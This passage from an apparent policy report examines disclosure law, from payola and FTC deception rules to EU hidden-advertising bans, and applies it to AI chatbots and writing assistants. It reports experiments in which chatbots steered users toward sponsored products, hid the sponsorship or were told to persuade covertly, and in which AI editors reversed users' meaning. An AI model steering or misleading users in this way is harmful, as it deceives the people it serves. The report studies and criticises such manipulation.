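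The money often goes to a disc jockey or music director instead of the station. In 1960, after a scandal over record companies bribing disc jockeys, Congress added what is now Section 507. Both the person who pays and the person who accepts must disclose the payment before the broadcast, so that the station learns of it and can announce it. According to the FCC, hiding such a payment, known as payola, is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Paying for airplay is legal if the station tells the audience about the payment.

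The FCC asks complainants to explain why they believe somebody paid for airplay and to send any supporting documents. Few listeners could do so, since a song sounds the same whether or not a record company paid for it to be played.

### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC's rules apply to most other businesses. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material to a decision about a product or service. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived.

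An advertisement can fail this test even if every claim in it is true, because people give less weight to a seller's opinion than to an independent one. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) traces the principle to a newspaper column that described local restaurants' food, chefs and prices in the style of a feature article. The agency said in 1967 that the column needed the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type nearby. It added that an advertisement might copy a news article so exactly that the label would be "meaningless".

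Later cases involved infomercials disguised as consumer investigations, a sales letter made to look like a torn-out book review, and websites on which invented reporters tested weight-loss pills. At least one of those websites carried the word "Advertorial" in small print, and the FTC still considered it deceptive. Telling the truth later doesn't necessarily help either. In a 1976 case about encyclopaedia salespeople who posed as researchers to get inside, the FTC made them present a card stating their purpose before they entered.

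Paid search results are closer to the AI case, because the advertiser buys a position in an answer. FTC staff advised in 2002 that people expect results ranked by relevance, so a search engine must disclose when payment affects the ranking. By 2013 the agency had found a "decline in compliance", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. That June, FTC staff wrote to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and 17 specialised ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry*. Under the letter, as quoted by eWeek, a text label must state unambiguously that the result is advertising, be large enough to notice, and sit close to the result.

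The FTC's endorsement guides apply the same reasoning to people who recommend products. They require disclosure of any "material connection" that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much it trusts the recommendation. Cash, free products, employment and family ties all count. Advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries such as advertising agencies can all be liable. Since 2023 the guides have described a clear disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand.

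### Hidden advertorials in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One entry bans editorial content that promotes a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. Another, which has applied since 2022, covers undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. An authority does not have to show that either practice affected anyone's decisions, so a violation is easier to prove than under the FTC's test.

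In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Peek & Cloppenburg* (C-371/20) that payment for a promotion need not be money. Anything with an asset value can count, including the right to use photographs, if there is a definite link between that benefit and the promotion. The case involved two independent German clothing retailers that share the name. The one based in Düsseldorf organised a shopping night with the fashion magazine *Grazia* and supplied free photographs for the double-page spread that invited readers to it. The case reached the court because the Hamburg retailer, a competitor, had a reason to sue. Such suits make enforcement less dependent on what readers notice.

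### The enforcement record

The biggest payola cases of this century began when Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, subpoenaed record companies' emails. They showed promoters offering trips, electronics and money for airplay. In 2005 and 2006 Sony BMG agreed to pay $10 million, Warner $5 million, Universal $12 million and EMI $3.75 million. Four radio groups, including Clear Channel and CBS Radio, paid $12.5 million in 2007 to settle the FCC's investigation. All these sums are far larger than the criminal fine in Section 507, but the companies paid them only after an official with the power to demand emails decided to investigate.

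In 2017 the FCC proposed a fine of about $13.4 million against Sinclair, a large owner of television stations. Its stations and others had run items promoting a cancer charity more than 1,700 times without properly disclosing that the charity had paid for them. Many of the items were in the style of news reports. Sinclair settled in 2020 for $48 million, the most any broadcaster had paid the FCC. The settlement also covered claims about a failed merger and about negotiations over carrying its channels, so not all of the amount can be attributed to hidden sponsorship.

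The FTC's best-known case of this type ended without a fine. In 2015 the department store Lord & Taylor gave 50 fashion influencers a dress and between $1,000 and $4,000 each to post an Instagram photo of themselves wearing it. The contracts required them to mention the brand but did not require them to disclose the payment. The posts reached 11.4 million users and the dress sold out. Under the 2016 settlement the company promised not to pass off paid promotion as independent opinion again.

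Compliance is poor where there are many advertisers and the sums are small. The European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers for a sweep published in 2024. Almost all (97%) posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok that looked mainly at beauty, fitness and gaming, counted 751 undisclosed advertisements and 52 disclosed ones, excluding the formal advertisements that TikTok sells. The researchers had to infer from a video's content that it was promotional, so some of the 751 may have been unpaid enthusiasm, but the gap is still very large.

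### Why disclosure rules outlasted the balance duty

Congress first required newspapers to mark paid articles as advertisements in 1912 and broadcasters to identify their sponsors in 1927. Both rules are older than the fairness doctrine. One reason they lasted is that officials only have to determine whether someone paid, without deciding which issues are controversial or which views deserve a hearing. In 1981, the FCC upheld three fairness complaints, all involving a failure to identify a sponsor, which suggests that it found this much easier to establish than imbalance.

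Complying also costs a station little. A station that identifies a sponsor keeps the sponsor's money and loses only a few seconds of airtime, whereas the fairness doctrine could require it to provide airtime for free. The disclosure rule therefore gives stations little reason to avoid a subject. Sponsors lose more, because an audience that knows about the payment may trust the message less, which is why some still pay to keep their sponsorship undisclosed.

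Disclosure rules also have the support of honest advertisers, who dislike competing with disguised ones, and of publishers, who benefit when readers can trust unpaid articles. State prosecutors, competitors and the FTC can all bring cases, so enforcement does not depend on one agency's willingness to act.

Industry may also tolerate disclosure rules because it often breaks them and the penalties are seldom heavy. Lord & Taylor's settlement, for example, is unlikely to deter many advertisers. Sponsorship rules can also be used politically. In January 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr opened an investigation into whether the sponsor messages on NPR and PBS stations amounted to prohibited commercials. But an official who wants to use a disclosure rule against an opponent needs at least some evidence of a payment, which the fairness doctrine did not require.

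### How often people notice a label

Labels work only if people see and understand them, and studies of native advertising (advertisements that resemble the articles around them) suggest that people often don't. When Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a sponsored article on a news page, varying the wording and position of the label, only 17 recognised it as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, 90% looked at a label in the middle of the article, while 40% looked at one at the top, where publishers usually put it. Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski later found that about 9% of 738 American adults recognised a sponsored article as advertising.

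In a small study published in 2017 as *Blurred Lines*, FTC staff took real search and native advertisements and made the labels plainer and more prominent, following the agency's advice. More people then recognised the advertisements, although many still missed some of them. The wording and position of a label therefore matter, and a legal duty to disclose may achieve little if it leaves both to the advertiser.

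Chatbots make advertising harder to recognise because an advertisement can be part of the answer. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised advertising into its replies. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that 49% of users in that study did not detect the advertising.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both what people chose and what they noticed. Their 2,012 participants each picked an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500, believing they would receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others used a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

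| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

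The last column gives the average accuracy score, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Moving the sponsored books into a chat had little effect by itself, so most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade.

The labelled chatbot still persuaded more than half of its users. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference from the unlabelled version, but their sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. The figures are compatible with the label lowering sponsored choices by about 12 percentage points or having no effect. They also tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

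The conversations suggest that the "Sponsored" label was weak because it didn't disclose how the models treated the other books. The models praised sponsored books, but people's choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with how the models described the alternatives, which was flatly or with many warnings. The effect may be smaller for a mortgage, since people may be more careful with one than with a cheap book. It may also be larger in practice, because the researchers assigned sponsors at random, whereas a real company could match them to each user's tastes.

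A chatbot may also leave out the disclosure unless its developer ensures it appears. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with hidden instructions suggesting that they favour certain airlines. Eighteen of them recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they did not mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. The team found no false statements about prices or flight times, so a factual accuracy check would have passed all of these answers.

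Users can defend themselves if they suspect a problem. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with a similar main result, then tested short additions users could make to their requests. The most effective addition cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This remedy suits flights because prices fit in a table, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for someone who wants help with a post about nuclear energy.

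### How chatbots label advertising now

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would be labeled "sponsored", kept visually separate from the answer and not influence it. The system could choose ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. At first, OpenAI kept ads away from discussions of health, mental health and politics.

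ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used it and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) put its annualised revenue at $1 billion at the end of August. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's advertising rules between March and August. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors, as *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes.

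OpenAI's competitors differ in whether they accept paid material and where they put it. The table is based on the companies' own documents, which Qiu and Mei compared in May 2026.

| Service | Treatment of advertising |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, after a sentence explaining how the advertisement relates to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Above or below the AI summary, and inside it in some markets |
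| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but conversations may affect which advertisements Meta shows elsewhere |
| Perplexity | Product listings that advertisers cannot pay to enter |
| Claude | None, and Anthropic rules out sponsored links and paid influence on answers |

ChatGPT separates advertisements from answers in its software as well as its layout. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a dedicated language model that interprets what the user wants before an auction selects the advertisement. EconoTimes explains that this system runs apart from the one that writes the reply, so a fault in one doesn't delay the other. An inspector could check this separation, but an ordinary user cannot. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that nobody outside the company can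 tell whether it has tuned the answers to favour a product. If it had, its promise that advertising does not influence answers would be false, and the FTC could act against the false promise without a new rule.

New formats bring advertisements closer to the conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September. In the test, a user who clicks an advertisement can chat with an agent sponsored by a business. The next month, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual advertisements, including some that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Both formats have a visible starting point where a label can go. But if a user copies the sponsored agent's advice into an email to a friend, the label isn't copied with it.

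Companies have a reason to make advertising labels hard to notice. In an experiment cited in *Monetizing Intelligence*, disclosing an advertisement reduced users' trust in the AI because they thought it was less neutral. The result also gives regulators good evidence that sponsorship is material.

### Applying disclosure rules to AI editing

Suppose an accounting software company pays the maker of a writing assistant to promote its product in users' posts. A shop owner asks the assistant for help with a post about organizing her paperwork. The assistant adds a sentence praising the software, and she publishes the post without thinking much about it. Her followers see a recommendation from someone they know, but she wasn't paid for it and may never have used the product.

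This fits the FTC's test well, because the assistant's maker has left out a fact that would matter to the writer and to anyone thinking of buying the software. But the writer and her readers need different disclosures. A notice in the editing window tells only the writer, who can delete the sentence. Her readers would need a label in the published post itself, and a law requiring that would have to survive a harder First Amendment challenge. The simplest solution is for the assistant to show the paid sentence separately, marked as advertising, and leave it out unless she chooses to add it. If she does add it, her readers still would not know why she mentioned the product.

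Section 507 offers a way to deal with long supply chains. If a social network licenses its assistant from a developer that a sponsor has paid, the network may not know about the payment, just as a radio station may not know that its disc jockey has taken a bribe. A similar law for AI would require the sponsor and the developer to report the payment to the network, which would have to tell its users. The law could adopt the broad definition of payment from *Peek & Cloppenburg*, so that a company could not avoid the duty by paying in free data or discounted computing power.

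Political sponsors are harder to regulate. The FTC's 2015 policy covers only commercial speech, and it defines materiality in terms of decisions about products and services. If a pressure group paid to make posts more favourable to gun rights, readers might change their minds without buying anything. The person writing with the assistant has a stronger claim to disclosure, because the assistant is itself a product. The FTC reasoned in its search guidance that people would want to know about paid rankings when deciding which search engine to use, and people choosing a writing assistant would surely want to know that a lobby had paid for its opinions. Section 317 does cover sponsored political material, but it binds only broadcasters. A law on paid slant would need to cover political material, as Section 317 does, and apply beyond broadcasting, as the FTC Act does.

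These rules don't cover the slants that researchers have measured in AI editing, since nobody is known to have paid for them. X's instructions for Grok are the company's own choice. An assistant that improved posts about its maker's products would come closer to undisclosed advertising. No third party would have paid, but the endorsement guides treat ownership and employment as material connections, and a rule for AI could do the same.

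### When payment leaves no advertisement to label

The accounting example is an easy case because the paid sentence names a product. A sponsor might get more for its money from a change that doesn't name its product. Qiu and Mei give the example of a dominant treadmill manufacturer paying for advice that people should invest in a good treadmill. They also describe sponsors paying to steer users toward particular links or services, and to shape users' preferences over many conversations. In each case, no single sentence is the advertisement. A trade association could similarly pay to have an AI editor make users' posts about its industry slightly more favorable, and every word would still look like the user's own.

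Researchers are already designing ways to sell this sort of influence. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which advertisers bid for changes inside the model as it generates text. Stronger changes make the brand more prominent in the answer. Qiu and Mei knew of no company that had publicly documented an auction for sponsored content inside a chatbot's replies, but a company that sold such influence secretly would have no reason to document it.

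An auditor could still measure the effect of a payment by comparing what the system does with and without it. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as this difference, and the same idea works for slant. Say the trade association represents rooftop solar installers and has paid for a line in the assistant's hidden instructions. The auditor runs 500 posts about solar power through the assistant twice, and the directional bias is +0.02 without the line and +0.07 with it. The payment therefore accounts for +0.05, and the other +0.02 is unintended slant.

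The comparison is inexpensive if the association paid for an instruction or a higher ranking for certain sources, because the company can switch either off. But if the association paid the developer to include thousands of favourable articles in the training data, a clean comparison requires training a second model without them, which could be very expensive for a large system. An older version of the model is a poor substitute because it will differ in many other ways. The auditor might have to rely on contracts and payment records to show that a sponsor influenced the training, without being able to measure by how much.

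Some sponsors can avoid paying the AI company. Sellers already rewrite their web pages so that chatbots will use them, and one study that Qiu and Mei cite found that adding quotations, statistics and citations could raise a source's visibility by up to about 40%. An interest group could also publish large amounts of text in the hope that developers will train on it. Because the developer has received no payment and may not know about the effort, a disclosure duty would not apply.

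If the developer has taken money, a general notice that sponsors may influence the assistant would be true but not very useful. A writer could not tell which posts were affected or in which direction, and vague warnings about biased AI have failed in experiments. A notice naming the sponsor and the topic would be better, though it would still have to reach readers. The FTC recognised in 1967 that an advertisement can imitate an article too closely for any label to work, and paid slant inside a user's own sentences seems to be a clear example of the same problem. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims altogether. For AI editing, that would mean banning companies from taking money to influence a model's training, instructions or tone, while letting them sell labelled advertisements beside the text. Investigators could enforce the ban by tracing payments,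 much as Spitzer did with the record companies, without having to decide what an unslanted post about solar power looks like.

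## Treating hidden steering of AI as consumer deception

Rules on undisclosed advertising depend on finding a sponsor. In July 2026 the FTC proposed using the same ban on deception against AI companies that steer their systems toward ideological aims without telling users, even if nobody paid them to. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply most directly to designed slant.

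### From marketing claims to deception

AI companies advertise their systems as accurate and helpful. The FTC quotes xAI, which calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and Anthropic, which describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC infers from such claims, and from the purpose of a tool for solving problems, that users expect the best answer the system can give. If a company secretly builds the system to pursue another aim, the agency argues, it misleads those users about something that matters to them, which is deception under Section 5.

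The statement gives the example of a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". According to Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* (2026), hallucinations, which are false statements that no one intended the model to make, would not be enough by themselves to count as deception.

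A company could still steer its model if it told users. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that the draft emphasises disclosure and does not prohibit steering outright. But the company would have to tell users clearly that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones they asked for or would expect, and it could not hide this in the fine print. The further those objectives departed from users' expectations, the more "persistent and prominent" the notice would have to be.

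### The executive order and Colorado's law

The proposal began with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. In it, President Trump told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order set a 90-day deadline, but the agency took more than six months. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the draft, and chairman Andrew Ferguson said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American "global dominance in artificial intelligence".

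Among state laws, the draft mainly targets Colorado's AI Act, which was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The FTC said the act appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. It argued that a company might make its outputs less accurate to avoid liability in Colorado and then hide this from its customers. Complying with state law would be no defence, and federal law would override any state law that required the deception.

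Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute. The draft acknowledges that the state had recently revised the act. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations (2026) added that the law had not yet taken effect and that the FTC could not cite any consumer whom a company had deceived by complying with such a law.

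The claim that federal law overrides state law is weak even if one accepts the rest of the argument. ICLE, a free-market research centre that shares the FTC's concern about state regulation, knew of no state AI law that would prevent a company from also obeying Section 5. Sayyed (2026), a former director of policy planning at the FTC, argues that the disclosure option undercuts the claim of a conflict, because a company could satisfy both governments by following Colorado's law and telling its users so.

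The statement would not have the force of law even in final form. The FTC would have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court that Section 5 covers steering. On 19 August, Holland & Knight (2026) still described the statement as proposed.

### What users expect from a chatbot

The FTC's draft calls it "eminently reasonable" for consumers to expect truthful outputs, but cites no survey or complaints to show that they do. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, note that the FTC reminds companies in the same draft to have evidence for their claims. They also think the FTC's quotations undermine its case, because "truth-seeking" and "safe" are different promises and customers can choose between products on that basis.

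Surveys don't clearly support the FTC either. The Lawyers' Committee cites polls in which many Americans say they distrust AI, but general distrust doesn't show what someone expects from a particular answer. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, cites a British survey in which 91% of adults said that developers and users of AI should treat people fairly, and argues that consumers may reasonably expect an AI system to obey anti-discrimination law. But people can want fairness without expecting to get it.

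ICLE doubts that a reasonable user would expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality, given what the companies tell their customers. OpenAI warns that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and the terms for Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek contain similar warnings. ICLE also thinks a court might dismiss Grok's "truth-seeking" slogan as puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on.

These warnings don't fully rebut the FTC's argument, because they cover mistakes rather than the deliberate choices the draft addresses. A user who knows that a chatbot gets dates wrong has no reason to suspect that its developer has told it to favour one side. The experiments on writing assistants give the FTC some support, since most participants were unaware of the bias. People may distrust AI in general and still miss a slant in the text they are reading.

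### Steered away from what?

A company can steer a model away from an accurate answer only if an accurate answer exists. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no neutral version of a language model for a developer to restore. A model that has learned only to predict text is of little use and may not even stop writing when it should. Developers use people's ratings to help turn it into an assistant. The choice of raters and their instructions affect the model's behaviour, so every usable chatbot has already been steered. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems.

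The objection is strong against the idea of a neutral model, but weaker when a company has added a particular instruction. When researchers auditing X's "Explain this post" button removed one guideline from Grok's prompt, most of the pro-life lean disappeared. They only had to compare the same model with and without the guideline, so they didn't need a neutral model. The test showed which way the guideline moved the answers, but not whether they were more accurate without it.

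Accuracy has a clear meaning for some AI systems. If a system reads medical scans, doctors can compare its diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have. A chatbot's individual factual claims can also be right or wrong, and a developer who secretly trained a model to give false crime figures would be a good target for the FTC. But the question of whether the death penalty is just has no accurate answer. An answer can also favour one side through its choice of facts, even if every statement in it is true.

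The draft does contain a standard that depends less on truth. Under it, a system should not be steered away from "the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users". Suppose someone asks for the best case against the death penalty, and the developer has secretly told the model to make such arguments weak. The user did not get what they asked for, whether or not the death penalty is just. The FTC would only have to show what the user requested and how the developer frustrated that request.

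Civil rights and consumer groups also reject the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that would make the recommendations better reflect who is qualified, which is what an employer wants to know. Some fairness rules may still reduce a system's accuracy by some measures, but the FTC would have to show this for each rule and each system.

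### Whose ideology counts as a distortion

The draft's examples of distortion focus on left-wing slant. It warns about developers who try to correct historical injustices or pursue "so-called 'equity'", and it cites a White House claim that states want AI companies to insert "left-wing ideology". An even-handed policy would also apply to X's guideline on "challenging mainstream narratives" if it led Grok toward an aim that users did not expect. The examples give little reason to think the FTC had such a case in mind.

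Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that if the FTC applied the same policy to newspapers, one that claimed to report the truth but had an undisclosed slant would have to change its editing or carry a disclaimer that satisfied the agency. They add that a future commission could use the policy against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. That political risk exists whether or not the First Amendment protects AI outputs as it protects newspapers.

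Many of the FTC's natural allies reached similar conclusions. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, share the agency's worry about conflicting state rules and count more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. But they call the proposal a Pandora's box and object to "algorithmic speech policing". The libertarian Cato Institute agrees that some state AI laws threaten free speech, but wants the FTC to use its own powers with restraint.

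Supportive comments are harder to find. The closest is *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) from FDD, a national security think tank. It argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help, but it also finds the proposal incomplete. Most of these organisations already had firm views on speech or regulation, so their opposition is weak evidence of what ordinary users expect.

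The critics do accept that the FTC can act against false claims about what an AI product does. It has already done so against companies that sold a "robot lawyer", a weapons scanner and a face recognition system. In another case, the FTC alleged that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when tests on general content found it was 53% accurate. The agency only had to decide whether the detector worked as advertised, not whether AI-written text was a good thing.

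### The government as a customer

Trump had already tried to discourage ideological slant through federal purchasing. His July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful when users seek facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor loses its contract for breaking these terms and failing to fix the problem, it may also have to pay for removing its system.

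In a December 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put this into their contracts. Vendors must supply basic documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, along with guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

The government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what others sell, so Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the order may be lawful. But the order's definition of neutrality is no less political than the FTC's, because it lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism as objectionable ideas. The rules could also affect the public indirectly if a developer finds it cheaper to sell everyone the model it built for federal customers.

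The order's most useful feature for regulating slant is that vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The three groups think a law requiring such disclosure might survive a constitutional challenge, because the company would only be publishing instructions it had already written. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts. The audit of X's button relied on a published system prompt. However, if slant is unintended, the system prompt may contain no instruction that reveals it.

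### Missouri's letters about Trump

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots might be misleading consumers in breach of state law. The letters followed a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and three put Trump last. Bailey demanded internal records on whether the companies had designed their systems to produce such answers. He also suggested that they might lose their legal immunity for content created by others.

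Bailey treated the ranking as a matter of historical fact, but ranking presidents is a judgement, and any order would have offended somebody. Six chatbots' answers to one question are also very weak evidence of a consistent slant, let alone a deliberate one. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had apparently declined to give a ranking.

The letters show how an official could use a broad theory of deception to pressure a company without winning a case. Responding to a demand for internal records takes time and legal fees, and the easiest way for a company to avoid another demand is to make its chatbot refuse political questions or treat the official's party more favorably. The FTC's draft could invite similar demands because it doesn't specify which aims count as "unexpected".

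### What an editing button promises

A company that offers to improve a post "while keeping your meaning" makes a much narrower promise than one that advertises a truthful chatbot. An investigator can test it by comparing the draft with the edited version. If a post against nuclear energy comes back in favour of it, the company has broken its promise, and the investigator doesn't have to decide whether nuclear energy is a good idea. LinkedIn comes close to making this kind of promise with its new proofreading tool, which is meant to leave the user's voice alone.

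Suppose the FTC tests such a button on 1,000 posts about nuclear energy, half for and half against. Readers who don't know which texts are originals judge each text's position. Their judgments show that the button made 90 of the 500 opposing posts supportive and 5 of the 500 supportive posts opposed. It reversed the writer's position in 95 of the 1,000 posts, or 9.5%. The gap between 90 and 5 also suggests a slant, but the FTC wouldn't need that evidence to show that the promise was false.

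These numbers are invented, but the failure is realistic. In the editing tests, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 3 12B both reversed the meaning of many posts despite instructions to preserve it. The researchers wrote those instructions, so the results don't show that either developer broke a promise to its customers. Still, given these reversals, a company should test its tool before promising customers that it will preserve their meaning.

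Deception law could also cover unintended slant in this situation, a problem the FTC's draft mostly leaves out. Section 5 doesn't require intent, so a company that falsely claimed its tool preserved meaning could be liable even if it sincerely believed the claim. Advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so a company that made this claim without testing it would already be at risk, whereas its ignorance would help it under the news distortion rule.

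The promise would not cover every kind of slant. If a tool moves each post by 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, hardly any writer could say that it had changed their meaning, yet the shifts could add up across a network. Exaggeration is a borderline case. Turning "might be useful" into a call to action arguably changes the meaning, but the FTC would need to find out whether ordinary users agree. A small lean would be easier to test against a promise to treat both sides alike, because the FTC could measure directional bias, but few companies have a reason to make that promise.

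Readers of the edited posts are in a weaker position because the company has promised them nothing. The ACLU notes that the FTC has interpreted "consumer" to include workers whom an employer assesses with an AI tool. This interpretation might help readers, but the agency would still have to show that the company, and not just the person who posted the text, had misled them.

X's "Explain this post" is a harder case than an editing button. Grok adds its own claims about someone else's post, so there is no earlier version to compare them with. X could argue that its guideline helps Grok find the truth, and the FTC would have to rule on the facts about abortion to prove otherwise. X has published the prompt, but that might not count as adequate disclosure under the draft, since few users will read it.

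An editing company could try to avoid liability by removing "while keeping your meaning" and offering only to "improve" the post. The FTC would then have to argue that the button still implies a promise to keep the user's meaning. That is more plausible than an implied promise of accuracy from a chatbot, because someone who writes against gun control and clicks "improve" surely doesn't expect a post in favour of it. The agency could test this by showing users before-and-after examples and asking which they would accept as improvements.

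## Bans on subliminal and manipulative techniques

A deception case needs a promise or an impression that turns out to be false. Bans on subliminal techniques concern the way a message reaches people, so they can apply even if the message is true and the company has promised nothing.

### From a cinema in New Jersey to the FCC

These bans grew out of an experiment whose reported results may never have occurred. On 12 September 1957 the market researcher James Vicary told a press conference that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey. The words appeared for three milliseconds every five seconds during showings of the film *Picnic* over six weeks, according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*. Vicary claimed that sales rose 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola. He never explained how he had controlled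 the experiment, and First Things' *Eat Popcorn* reports that the advertising historian James Twitchell thinks he made the figures up. In 1962 Vicary admitted that his data were "too small to be meaningful", according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*

By then, about 20 members of Congress had written to the FCC, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported, and some people who complained to the FTC feared that the technique could "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies. The FCC's chairman replied that the agency reviewed a station's programming, including its advertising, when its licence came up for renewal. One television station had already been experimenting with the technique for two months and two radio stations had used a version in sound, without the audience or the FCC noticing, according to Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era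 Slips In While Audience Not Looking*.

The FCC set out its policy in a public notice of 24 January 1974. It apparently never wrote a separate regulation, and its rulebook entry, reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*, only refers readers to the notice and a 1977 bulletin. The FCC considered subliminal messages contrary to the public interest because, whether or not they work, they "clearly are intended to be deceptive", so it did not have to decide whether Vicary had been right. According to Time, it allowed at least one exception, letting a station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, use a subliminal message in an emergency.

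European broadcasting law has similar bans. The EU's audiovisual directive forbids subliminal techniques in commercial communications such as advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Britain's Communications Act 2003 goes further by requiring Ofcom to keep all programmes free of techniques that could influence people's minds without their being fully aware of it.

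### The "RATS" advertisement

The best-known American dispute came during the 2000 presidential campaign. A Republican commercial attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan showed the word "RATS", a fragment of "bureaucrats", for a thirtieth of a second, in letters larger than any others in the advertisement (PBS NewsHour's *Bush Defends "Rats" Ad* (2000)). Its producer called this "purely accidental". George W. Bush's chief media consultant had approved the commercial and said he had not noticed the word, according to News On 6 (2000). Bush said that "one frame out of 900" hardly made a conspiracy.

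Two Democratic senators complained to the FCC, though CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC* reported that the commercial was already coming off the air. The FCC has no power over campaigns, so it wrote to 217 television stations that might have shown the commercial. CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt* reports that it asked whether executives had known about the word and, if so, why they had broadcast the commercial. If the consultant who approved the commercial missed the word, a busy station could plausibly say it had missed it too. A policy that assumes intent to deceive is hard to apply to a broadcaster that didn't know what it was showing.

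It is also doubtful that subliminal messages have much effect. Researchers have obtained most of their effects in highly artificial situations, and Scientific American reports that newer research shows an influence on behaviour only under certain circumstances. By contrast, the biased writing assistants that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested shifted opinions with visible text alone. The two kinds of experiment measured different things, but the evidence for the visible technique looks stronger than the evidence that prompted the bans.

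### Hidden words and visible slant

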